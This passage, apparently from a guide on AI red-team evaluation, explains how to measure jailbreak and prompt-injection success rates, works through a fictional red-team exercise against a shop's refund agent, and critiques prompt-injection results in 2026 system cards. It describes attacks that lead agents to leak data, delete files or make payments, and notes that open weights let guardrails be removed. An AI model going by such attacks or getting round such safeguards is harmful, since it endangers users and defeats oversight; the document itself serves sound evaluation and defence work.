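| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

The weights seem to help on the first three models, by 8 to 11 points, but even this comparison isn't fully controlled. There were four times as many black-box attacks as white-box ones, which gives the black-box column more chances of a high score, while the white-box attacks made far more calls per request. Half the requests were chosen because they were easy to get answered without an attack and half because they were hard, so the rates don't describe requests in general.

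An attacker who has the weights can change the model as well as study it, and these four attacks don't measure that. In the talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies says, without giving figures, that safeguards have improved much less where attackers can manipulate the weights directly, because they can remove any guardrails. The gains on closed systems came partly from separate classifiers that screen conversations, and someone running a downloaded model can leave those out. For an open model, the cost of retraining it to stop refusing may therefore matter more than its resistance to any prompt.

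Only a closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can test it with white-box attacks. Without such a test, outsiders can't tell whether the model is robust or just hard to study.

### More knowledge should never make an attack weaker

The Qwen3-8B row can't describe the true effect of having the weights. An attacker who has them can still run all 16 black-box attacks, so the success rate with full access must be at least 97%, not 78%. In general, if $\mathcal{A}_K$ is the set of attacks that an attacker with knowledge $K$ can run, and $K'$ includes everything in $K$, then

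$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{K'}}\mathrm{ASR}(a)\;\ge\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{K}}\mathrm{ASR}(a).$$

If a measured result breaks this rule by more than chance would explain, the tester's white-box attacks were too weak or too few. On images, the usual cause is masked gradients. *Square Attack* gives an example, a digit classifier trained to resist L∞ changes and then tested with an L2 budget of 2.0. Projected gradient descent from 100 random starts left the classifier with 59.8% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 16.7%.

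Gradients are a less reliable guide for attacks on text because the attacker has to replace whole tokens. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the gradient attack GCG had succeeded on 54% of the requests, and Andriushchenko and colleagues later succeeded on all of them using token probabilities. Extra information can also fail to help an attacker who has only black-box access. When Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to services that return only the top label's score, it usually did worse than an attack that ignores the score, so nobody yet knew how to use that score well.

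The practical remedy is to test each level of access with the attacks from all weaker levels too, and to count a goal as reached if any attack succeeds. If attacks reach 78% of goals with gradients and 97% without them, the figure for an attacker with full access then becomes at least 97%. The attempt budgets also have to be comparable.

### What to assume about the attacker

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a test should give the attacker. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows everything about the system. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. A leaked key is easy to replace, but a developer whose model weights leak can't quickly train a new model with different weaknesses.

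Testers have other reasons to assume that the attacker has full knowledge. Attackers may not need to know what is kept secret, because they can train a substitute model or learn from queries, as they did with spam filters and PDF detectors. Attack techniques also improve, so a model that was safe behind an interface that returns only labels when a targeted attack took 2.7 million queries may not be safe now. A defence that truly withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands attackers who know less, so testers don't have to guess what each attacker knows.

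Other researchers want tests to match the limits of real attackers. Suya and colleagues cite an analysis by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found that real attackers prefer effective methods that take little effort and are easy to automate, and that the effort that matters is the total needed to complete an attack. Lowd and Meek made a similar objection about spammers in 2005. A developer who rejects every defence that fails against an attacker with full knowledge may discard some that would stop most of the attacks a service actually receives.

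A realistic test can include a query limit, but the limit must be low enough to hinder the attacker. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, even 2.7 million queries would take only 25 hours. A system that detects long runs of nearly identical images might be a bigger obstacle, and a test that leaves out such monitoring would overstate the risk from an outsider.

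A test that assumes the attacker has full knowledge is the right way to find out whether a weakness exists and how bad it could get, but it doesn't show how likely a particular outsider is to exploit it. A test with limited knowledge estimates that likelihood, though a good result applies only to attackers with the same access, methods and budget. For a model with public weights, only full-knowledge tests make sense as a basis for a release decision, since the developer can't take the weights back.

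For a hosted model, the difference between the two results is worth measuring because it shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. In the MELON test described earlier, keeping the defence secret lowered the attack's success rate by 19 points. The developer would lose that advantage as soon as someone published or guessed the design. The developer would also need to measure the lower rate again whenever a better public attack appeared.

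## Designing one exercise that measures all three

A tester can measure attempts, input changes and attacker knowledge together by trying every level of knowledge with every kind of input change, making the same number of attempts for each combination. The example below does this for a fictional online shop's customer-service agent, and its results are also fictional.

### The plan

The agent answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. It runs on a model whose weights anyone can download, behind a filter that blocks suspicious messages. The tester writes 100 goals, such as getting a refund for an order that is too old or learning another customer's address. The tester also defines three attackers, each of whom knows everything the previous one does.

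- The *customer* sees only the agent's replies.
- The *insider* also knows the agent's written instructions and how the filter works.
- The *insider with weights* can also practise on a private copy of the model.

Each goal has a plainly worded request. The attacker may change it in one of three ways, and each wider class of changes includes the narrower ones.

- *Spelling and layout* allows up to ten character edits that leave the meaning alone.
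- *Paraphrase* allows any rewording with the same meaning.
- *Any text* allows up to 2,000 characters of anything, including invented stories.

Three attackers and three classes of change make nine cells. With 50 attempts at each goal in each cell, the exercise needs $3\times3\times100\times50=45{,}000$ attempts.

An attempt is one message to the live agent with the filter on. An attack program writes the message under the same computing limit in every cell. It starts fresh each time, so it can't learn from earlier replies. The tester restores the order database after every attempt. The attempts run in random order, so a filter update halfway through would affect all nine cells alike. As a control, the tester sends each unchanged request 50 times, which adds 5,000 attempts.

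The exercise should start with a trial run of a few goals in each cell. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends alternating small debugging runs with larger ones until the set-up works. The guide mainly covers capability tests and leaves red teaming out of scope, as does the draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Most of the statistical methods still apply to red teaming, but the advice on tuning needs adapting.

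### Reading the results

Each cell of this table gives the share of goals reached within 1, 10 and 50 attempts (ASR@1, ASR@10 and ASR@50). All the numbers are invented.

| Attacker | Spelling and layout | Paraphrase | Any text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 1 / 4 / 8% | 3 / 11 / 20% | 6 / 30 / 52% |
| Insider | 2 / 6 / 11% | 6 / 18 / 31% | 18 / 41 / 55% |
| Insider with weights | 3 / 8 / 15% | 9 / 24 / 38% | 27 / 48 / 58% |

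The three numbers in each cell show the effect of more attempts. Reading across a row shows the effect of more freedom to change the input, and reading down a column shows the effect of more knowledge. An attacker can also make up for less knowledge, less freedom or fewer attempts with more of another. A customer who may write anything reaches 30% of goals in 10 attempts, about the same share as an insider limited to paraphrase reaches in 50.

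In the "any text" column, extra knowledge helps mainly when attempts are few. On a single attempt, the insider with weights reaches 27% of goals and the customer 6%. After 50 attempts, the figures are 58% and 52%. Knowledge seems to help the attacker reach goals sooner, but it adds few that a customer couldn't reach by trial and error. In this column, keeping the instructions secret therefore gives the shop real protection if it can limit each attacker to a few attempts, but hardly any if attackers can keep trying. Secrecy still matters under paraphrase after 50 attempts, when the insider with weights reaches 38% of goals and the customer 20%.

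The control affects how to read the "spelling and layout" column. If the unchanged requests reached five goals in 50 attempts, most of the customer's 8% could come from repetition alone.

### Why the number of goals matters most

If an attack reaches 20% of 100 goals, the standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{100}}=4\text{ points},$$

whether the attacker had five attempts at each goal or 500. Each goal contributes one yes or no, and the uncertainty comes from which goals happened to be on the list. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so here it runs from roughly 12% to 28%.

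Repeated attempts do improve an estimate of the average single-attempt rate, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a score into a part from differences between questions and a part from randomness in the answers. For $n$ goals with $K$ attempts each,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{goals}}+V_{\text{attempts}}/K}{n}}.$$

At an average success rate of 20%, the variance between goals and the variance between attempts at the same goal add up to 0.16. Suppose each is 0.08. With 100 goals, the standard error of the average is 4.0 percentage points for one attempt per goal, 3.1 for five and 2.9 for 50, and more attempts per goal cannot bring it below 2.8. One attempt at each of 400 goals gives a standard error of 2.0 points, so those 400 attempts estimate the average more precisely than 5,000 attempts at 100 goals.

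Treating the 5,000 attempts in a cell as independent would give a standard error of only 0.6 points. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers like this, because attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, and in one of Miller's examples it tripled the variance that remains however many times each question is repeated. For the shop, it could also hide goals that an attacker reaches only occasionally.

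Freenor and colleagues used similar reasoning to choose 384 attacks, which keeps the margin of error within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Halving the margin would have taken about 1,500 attacks. They stopped at 50 repeats per attack mainly to save computation, since further repeats hardly changed the estimates for individual attacks.

#### Two different questions

All of this assumes that the 100 goals stand for a wider population of things attackers might want. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population they represent. If the shop cares only about its own 100 goals, differences between goals add no uncertainty, and the standard error of the single-attempt rate in the example above would be $\sqrt{0.08/5000}$, or 0.4 points. Both figures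 are correct, but a report has to state whether its interval applies to the fixed set of goals or to the wider population.

#### Resampling by goal

The *bootstrap* gives an interval for any number in the table without a separate formula for each.

1. Draw 100 goals at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each goal drawn, take all its results from all nine cells.
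3. Recompute the whole table.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values for each number.

Moving whole goals keeps their attempts together and preserves the comparison between cells. Drawing individual attempts instead would repeat the pooling mistake.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual intervals, based on the normal distribution, are often far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. For the customer's 8% in the first cell, the usual interval runs from 2.7% to 13.3%, while the Wilson interval, an old alternative for small samples, runs from 4.1% to 15.0%. The bootstrap is also unreliable for small samples, and when no goal succeeds it gives an interval of zero to zero.

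### Comparing two cells

To plan a comparison, the tester chooses the smallest difference $\delta$ worth detecting. For independent goals, the number needed is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference for a single goal. The bracket squared is about 7.85 if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 10% from 20% with separate goals in each group gives $V=0.1\times0.9+0.2\times0.8=0.25$, so each group needs about 200 goals.

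Attacking the same goals under both conditions requires fewer goals than using a separate set for each, because goals that are easy or hard under both cancel out. Suppose 13% of goals succeed only under the second condition and 3% only under the first. Then $V=0.16-0.1^2=0.15$, and 118 goals are enough.

The shop's design uses the same goals in every cell, which allows a goal-by-goal comparison of the attackers. Under paraphrase with 50 attempts, the customer reaches 20 goals and the insider 31. Suppose the customer reached two goals that the insider missed, and the insider reached 13 that the customer missed. The paired difference is then 11 points, with an interval of about 4 to 18, so the insider's knowledge almost certainly helped. Their separate intervals, 13% to 29% and 23% to 41%, overlap, so they would not show this on their own.

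In the "any text" column, the customer and the insider with weights differ by six points after 50 attempts. If the customer alone achieved two goals and the insider alone achieved eight, the interval runs from about zero to 12 points, so the tester can't rule out that the weights made no difference. On a single attempt, the gap is 21 points, with an interval of about 14 to 28 if one attacker's success on a goal is unrelated to the other's.

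Nine cells allow 36 pairwise comparisons. Even if no cells differed, a 5% threshold would produce about two "significant" results on average. The tester should name the few comparisons that matter before the run and correct for the rest. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, applies a correction such as Holm's to every comparison it makes. Under Holm's method, the smallest of 36 p-values must be below $0.05/36$, or about 0.0014, to count as significant.

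### When goals are near-copies

A hundred goals are much less informative if they are ten versions each of ten ideas. With $m$ goals per family and a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same family, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on maths questions generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 questions from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten questions from each of ten templates. The correlation between questions from the same template was about 0.74. If the shop's goals were as closely related, the factor would be 7.7, the standard error at 20% would rise from 4 to 11 points, and the 100 goals would be equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

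The bootstrap should then draw whole families of goals, but it needs enough families to draw from. Qiu's nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time in a programming benchmark with tasks from only two sources. Using a correlation measured in a pilot study to widen the ordinary interval raised coverage to at least 93% for single-attempt scores. For success within 16 attempts, coverage was still only 76% with ten templates, so this repair isn't reliable for ASR@50, and writing more distinct goals is safer.

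### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the shop installs a better filter, and the customer then reaches none of the 100 goals in 50 attempts each. The chance of no success in $n$ independent trials, $(1-p)^n$, falls to 5% when the true rate $p$ is about $3/n$, so the 95% upper bound on the share of goals the customer can reach within 50 attempts is about 3%. To lower the bound to 1%, the shop would need 299 independent goals without a success.

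The trials here are goals, because repeated attempts at one goal aren't independent evidence about others. Dividing 3 by all 5,000 attempts would give a bound of 0.06%, which is far too low. Fifty failures at a single goal show only that the chance of success per attempt at that goal is probably below 6%. If the judge misses a quarter of real successes, the bound on goals rises from 3% to 4%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines how much a test with no failures should change our estimate of a model's failure rate. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. Finding no failures on an ordinary list of prompts is therefore good evidence that common failures are absent, but it does little to rule out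 rare ones.

A stronger attack can make up for a short list. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% on safe ones. One failed campaign is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from a list on which unsafe models fail 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. But if the attack works equally often on safe and unsafe models, its failure is not evidence of safety. The shop can check this by running the same attack with the new filter turned off. If the attack still reaches no goals, the zero is probably due to a weak attack.

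### Spending fewer attempts

The tester can save attempts without losing any information about ASR@50. The tester first makes ten attempts at every goal in every cell, 9,000 in all, and then continues to 50 only where all ten failed, because a goal reached within ten attempts is also reached within 50. In the shop's table, about 190 of the 900 combinations of goal and cell succeed within ten attempts. Skipping the other 40 attempts at each saves about 7,600, or 17% of the 45,000 attempts in a full run.

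The single-attempt rate must then come only from the first ten attempts, because all later attempts went to harder goals. In the example with equal variances, this raises the rate's standard error from 2.9 to 3.0 points.

The attempts saved could usefully go to the hardest goals, since these determine the results at large budgets. The customer who may write anything leaves 48 goals unreached after 50 attempts at each. Continuing to 200 attempts on those goals takes 7,200 more attempts and measures ASR@200 directly. For still larger budgets, SABER can make predictions from different numbers of attempts per goal, although Feng and colleagues found these less accurate than predictions from the same average number spread evenly.

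Checking the judge by hand can also take less work than it first appears. The table implies about 3,750 successful attempts, but they fall into only 288 combinations of goal and cell, and ASR@50 requires just one confirmed success in each.

The tester has to write down the stopping rule before the run. Suppose the tester compares two cells after every 20 goals and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. With five checks, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. A standard correction, published by the statistician Stuart Pocock in 1977, is to require a p-value below about 0.016 at each check. Stopping because the money has run out is less harmful if the goals were in random order and the decision didn't depend on the results.

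### Which goals to tune on

Somebody has to choose an attack program's settings and templates. Suppose 20 templates each have a true success rate of 20%, and the tester tries them all on the same 100 goals. If their results vary independently, the best template will score about 27% by luck, but only about 20% on new goals.

A result meant to generalise therefore needs separate goals for tuning. The International Network's guide recommends three sets with no overlap: a handful of items for exploring and, as a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. For the shop, that split could leave only 20 of the 100 goals for the final result, giving a standard error of about nine percentage points at a 20% success rate. It is better to write 50 extra goals for tuning and keep all 100 for the test.

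Related goals belong on the same side of the split. Qiu first separated templates by difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions behind the pilot templates were also in the test set at another level. The shop could make the same mistake by tuning on refunds for late orders and testing on refunds for late gifts.

An attack tuned against the judge used in the final test may exploit that judge's mistakes, so a different judge or a person should confirm its successes. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the model, prompts and judge used to build an attack from those used to test it.

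Tuning an attack on the test goals is the right choice when the question is whether an attacker can reach those particular goals. Someone who wants another customer's address will work on getting that address, so excluding that goal from tuning would understate the danger. Tuning on the test goals is also right for attacks that search for a new prompt for every goal, because the search is part of the attack. In both cases, the tester has to count all the tuning in the attacker's budget and limit the conclusion to the goals tested.

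### What to record and report

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret the shop's results.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, written instructions and tools |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and length limits |
| Safeguards | Which were on or off, their versions and any account limits |
| Access | What the attacker knew, and which models it practised on |
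| Goals | Number, families, and which ones served for tuning |
| Input changes | The limit for each class, and how the tester enforced it |
| Budget | Attempts per goal, all queries, helper models and the stopping rule |
| Judge | Version, instructions and error rates in each cell |
| Failed runs | Timeouts, crashes, retries and rejected inputs |
| Spending | Money, computing and staff hours, including tuning |

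Technical failures can change the main result. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 automated break-in attempts, the control program didn't retry when Claude's service was overloaded, so the measured completion rate was lower than the model would otherwise have achieved. In the shop's exercise, counting a timeout as a failed attack would make the agent look safer than it is. The tester should retry attempts that time out and report how many there were.

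The International Network's guide also recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model and the judge, mark which runs were for debugging, and report when a model mentions that it may be in a test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED), includes advice to disclose the evaluator's ties to the developer.

#### What a stranger would need

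Anyone with the complete logs can recompute the table. Repeating the attempts requires the same model version and filter, the database in its starting state, the goals, the attack program with its random seeds, and the judge's instructions. An exact repeat is no longer possible if the provider has retired the model or changed the filter.

Some of this material is dangerous to publish. ISED recommends publishing the method and a general description of the data, but sending working jailbreaks only to the developer or to trusted bodies such as government institutes. It also recommends keeping many test items private, because developers may train later models on anything published.

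An outside team that has only the public description can still write 100 new goals of the same kind and repeat the exercise. If the true success rate is 20%, the two results can easily differ by up to 11 points by chance alone, so a gap of that size wouldn't show that either team had made a mistake.

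## Judging a published exercise: prompt-injection tests in 2026 system cards

Outsiders rarely see the full logs of a developer's tests, so they usually have to rely on the *system card*, a document the developer publishes with a new model to describe how it was built and tested. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, and another for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Both report how well agents resist prompt injection, and both include results for Opus 5, which scored worse on several of the tests in September than in July.

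Newer models have come out since then, most recently in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two earlier cards are still good practice for reading such results, because they cover some of the same models under different test conditions.

### What each test measured

The July card has four tests of prompt injection.

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Where the attacks came from | Safeguards |
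|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 28 | Results for 1, 10 and 15 | A public competition | None added for Claude |
| Coding | 40 | 200 | Shade, an automated attacker | Off, then probes |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | Shade | Off, then probes |
| Browser use | 129 | 10 | Professional red teamers | Off, then auto mode |

The security company Gray Swan built its benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. The attacker tries to make the model take harmful actions that are hard to undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. The attacks come from competitions like the one Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, in which people wrote injections against leading models. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept attacks that worked across several of those models. The benchmark is a static test because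 it replays these attacks unchanged.

Shade, also from Gray Swan, combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new models.

The *probes* inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. *Auto mode* adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

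Anthropic leaves out some of the information an assessor needs. It describes the judge only for the browser test, where a program in each environment checks whether the injection worked. It reports no error rates for the judges and no success counts for individual scenarios. It's also unclear who chose the benchmark's attacks. In July, Anthropic wrote that "we selected" them, but in September it credited Gray Swan with selecting the enlarged set. A developer that picks the attacks could make its own test easier, though nothing suggests this happened.

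### One result in two units

In July's coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000. That rate makes the model look almost immune, but with 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of them. If every scenario had the same odds, those attempts would have broken about 27, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios.

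The count of 13 scenarios is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can keep trying against one target. The rate per attempt matters more when an attacker sends the same email to many people, because each agent is attacked only once. If the 0.56% rate carried over to real use, an email sent to a thousand agents would succeed against five or six of them.

In the computer-use test, the rate per attempt was nearly the same, at 0.54%, but all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where attacks worked 7.5% of the time. A reader who saw only the two rates would think the model was about equally vulnerable in both settings.

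Scenario counts can also vary a lot by chance. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had mistakenly let the newer Claude models reason before answering in earlier runs labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed. July's two coding results for Opus 5, with and without thinking, therefore came from nearly the same test, yet attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios in one and eight in the other.

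Mythos 5's July result was similarly odd. Attacks succeeded in eight coding scenarios without the probes and 11 with them, although a filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack. A gap of a few scenarios between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is safer. If attacks succeed in 13 of 40 scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval is about 20% to 48%.

### Why Opus 5 scored worse in September

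On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts against Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. Anthropic describes two changes made to the test between those dates.

One change was a larger set of attacks. Anthropic stopped reporting results for older models that had been targets in recent competitions, which allowed it to add data from those competitions to the benchmark. The benchmark grew by nine scenarios, to 37, and by about 670 attacks, to 1,804.

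The other change is that Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so requests that trigger the cybersecurity classifier go to Opus 4.8, as they do for real users. This makes the new results more representative of the product, though less informative about the named model.

Anthropic doesn't report how much each change contributed to the rise for Opus 5. If the model did as well as before on the 28 old scenarios, and all scenarios count equally, the success rate on the nine new ones must have averaged

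$$\frac{37\times4.8\%-28\times2.0\%}{9}\approx13.5\%.$$

That is nearly seven times the old rate, which could be because the newer attacks were stronger. Rerouting is a less likely explanation, because Opus 4.8 had scored 5.5% on the July benchmark and would have had to answer roughly 80% of the requests to raise the rate from 2.0% to 4.8%. Rerouting also made little difference to Fable 5.1, where attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 rerouted runs and 4 of 5,471 direct ones.

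In one set of benchmark figures, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 1.13% of rerouted runs and 1.43% of direct ones, yet its reported success rate for a single attempt is 0.6%. That overall rate should lie between the other two if all three count runs equally. Giving every scenario equal weight, however many runs it had, might account for the difference.

#### Rerouting in the coding test

In coding, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. The 40 scenarios and the budget of 200 attempts stayed the same. Here rerouting is the most likely cause, because Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. In July, attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded 7.03% of the time. Combining July's rates in those proportions gives

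$$0.57\times7.03\%+0.43\times0.56\%\approx4.2\%,$$

which is more than enough to explain the rise.

Anthropic uses rerouting to explain the differences between models in September, but not the change since July. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 provide better evidence about that change, because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Gray Swan tested Mythos 5 in July without the blocking classifiers, 0.45% of attempts succeeded. In September, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5, and 9.70% of attempts succeeded.

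Sonnet 5 may not be a useful control, because the September card may simply repeat its July results. All its results with thinking, in both coding and computer use, are the same as in July apart from rounding, including an attack success rate of 0.3%. None of its requests went to another model, so matching results from a new run would suggest that the test had stayed the same.

The error in the "without thinking" runs can't explain the rise either, because the 0.56% and 2.68% both come from runs with thinking. But the error did hide a possible weakness in computer use. In July, attacks on Opus 5 seemed to succeed about equally often with thinking (0.54%) and without it (0.39%). In September, with the setting corrected, the rates were 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without it.

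Rerouting also means that a result listed under one model can mostly measure another. The coding result for Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. These were not a random sample, because the classifier had chosen which requests to let through. The 9.26% is the relevant figure for someone choosing a product, because it includes the rerouting. It is almost no evidence of how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks on its own.

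### Old attacks on new models

An attacker trained on older models has found a real weakness if it succeeds against a new one, but it may fail either because the new model is harder to attack or because its attacks only suit the older models. The second explanation could partly account for July's improvement in coding, from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. Anthropic identifies the models used to train Shade only as earlier Claude models, so it's unclear whether Opus 4.8 was one of them.

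Anthropic accepts this reasoning for the Gray Swan benchmark, saying that models attacked in the competitions usually do worse because people tailored their attacks to them. Selection probably adds to the effect, since attacks were included in the benchmark because they had worked on some of those models. In July, Anthropic warned that the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro weren't comparable for this reason, and the September card leaves out all models that had been targets. The same caution should apply to Shade and to September's browser test, whose attacks came from testing Opus 4.7.

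#### A stronger attacker

The September card also has results for a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of successful attempts for each model with thinking on, followed by how many of the 40 scenarios were broken.

| Model | Old Shade | New Shade | New Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |
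| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |

Opus 5 was the second most robust of the four models against the old attacker and the least robust against the new one. The scenarios and number of attempts were the same, so July's 0.56% was low mainly because the attacker was weak. Rerouting also affects these results, but Anthropic confirms that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

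For Fable 5.1, every successful attack came from the roughly 64% of requests that went to Opus 4.8, which implies a success rate of about 89% on those requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself produced a success. This is better evidence of its robustness than the 369 requests in the old test, although the classifier again determined which requests Fable 5.1 received.

The probes cut the success rate against Opus 5 by four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. That reduction would be a large improvement against a mass email but would make little difference against an attacker with 200 tries at one target.

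#### Does the test favour the attacker?

Anthropic argues that its tests with Shade favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact test scenarios and try each one many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic calls the threat model in the new version of Shade "highly permissive", but considers that version a useful stress test and plans to make it the main coding benchmark.

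The argument is right about knowledge of the scenarios, because an attacker who plants instructions on a public web page can't know what task an agent will be doing when it reads them. It is less convincing about the number of attempts, because an attacker can buy access to the same model and practise on their own agent, where the eventual victim can't see the failures.

Unlike a real attacker, the old version of Shade also couldn't adapt to the new model. In July, Anthropic put these results under a heading about "adaptive attackers", although for coding Shade had adapted to older models. The September heading omits the word "adaptive".

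A rate from a transferred attacker is therefore not a worst case, even if the attacker knows the scenarios. The 90.93% shows what a well-prepared attacker can do in these 40 scenarios without probes, and isn't an estimate of what happens to ordinary users. Anthropic doesn't name the models that the new Shade was trained against, so we can't tell how much of its strength came from longer training and how much from training against newer models.

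A direct test would let skilled people attack the newest model itself. Anthropic reported results from a bug bounty of this kind in earlier system cards, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up in July. The prompt-injection section of the September card has no bounty results.

### The zero in the browser test

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of July's 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this as a possible solution to the biggest security flaw in AI agents.

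Most of the credit belongs to auto mode, as the results for other models show.

| Model, with thinking | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 |

Auto mode protected Mythos 5 just as well, even though attacks succeeded in more than half of the scenarios without it. Opus 5 itself was much more robust than Opus 4.8, but the zero result with auto mode isn't evidence of that.

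Zero failures in 129 independent scenarios are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, by the rule for zero successes. That bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, with ten attempts each. Anthropic doesn't say that the red teamers designed their attacks to get past auto mode, so an attacker who studied it might do better.

Anthropic also doesn't report results with the probes alone, a setting that many people may use. Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always runs the probes, but auto mode is optional. The reported results are for auto mode and for no safeguards, a setting no customer has.

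September's browser test had 110 scenarios, down from 129 in July, and Anthropic doesn't explain why the number fell. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 18 scenarios against Fable 5, compared with 71 against Mythos 5 in July. Rerouting to Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have caused such an improvement, because Opus 4.8 had done even worse than Mythos 5. The new scenarios may have been easier to withstand, so the two tests shouldn't be used to measure progress.

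### Rankings of models and companies

Anthropic reported a new lowest attack success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark three times in about three months, for Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September. The tests also changed. By July, Anthropic had retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models were scoring close to the maximum, and in September its replacement grew by a third.

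July's record was also set by a very small margin. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.6% against Mythos 5, a difference of about a sixth of one scenario in a set of 28. September's record of 1.0%, for Fable 5.1, comes from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". That was true on the Gray Swan benchmark and in computer use. But attacks had a lower success rate against Sonnet 5 than against Opus 5 in July's coding test (0.31% vs. 0.56%) and in the browser test without safeguards (0.93% vs. 3.70%).

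The July results support comparisons with other companies more strongly than the September results do. In July, the best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, and two other versions of GPT-5.6 scored 30.4% and 43.9%. The 18-point gap between Opus 5 and Sol amounts to about five scenarios, so one or two unusual scenarios are unlikely to explain it.

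The test conditions weren't the same for every company, though. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards against prompt injection, while the Claude models were tested without any. Any such safeguards would have improved the other companies' results. Attacks from the competition may also transfer better to successors of the models that people attacked, which could have hurt some companies more than others.

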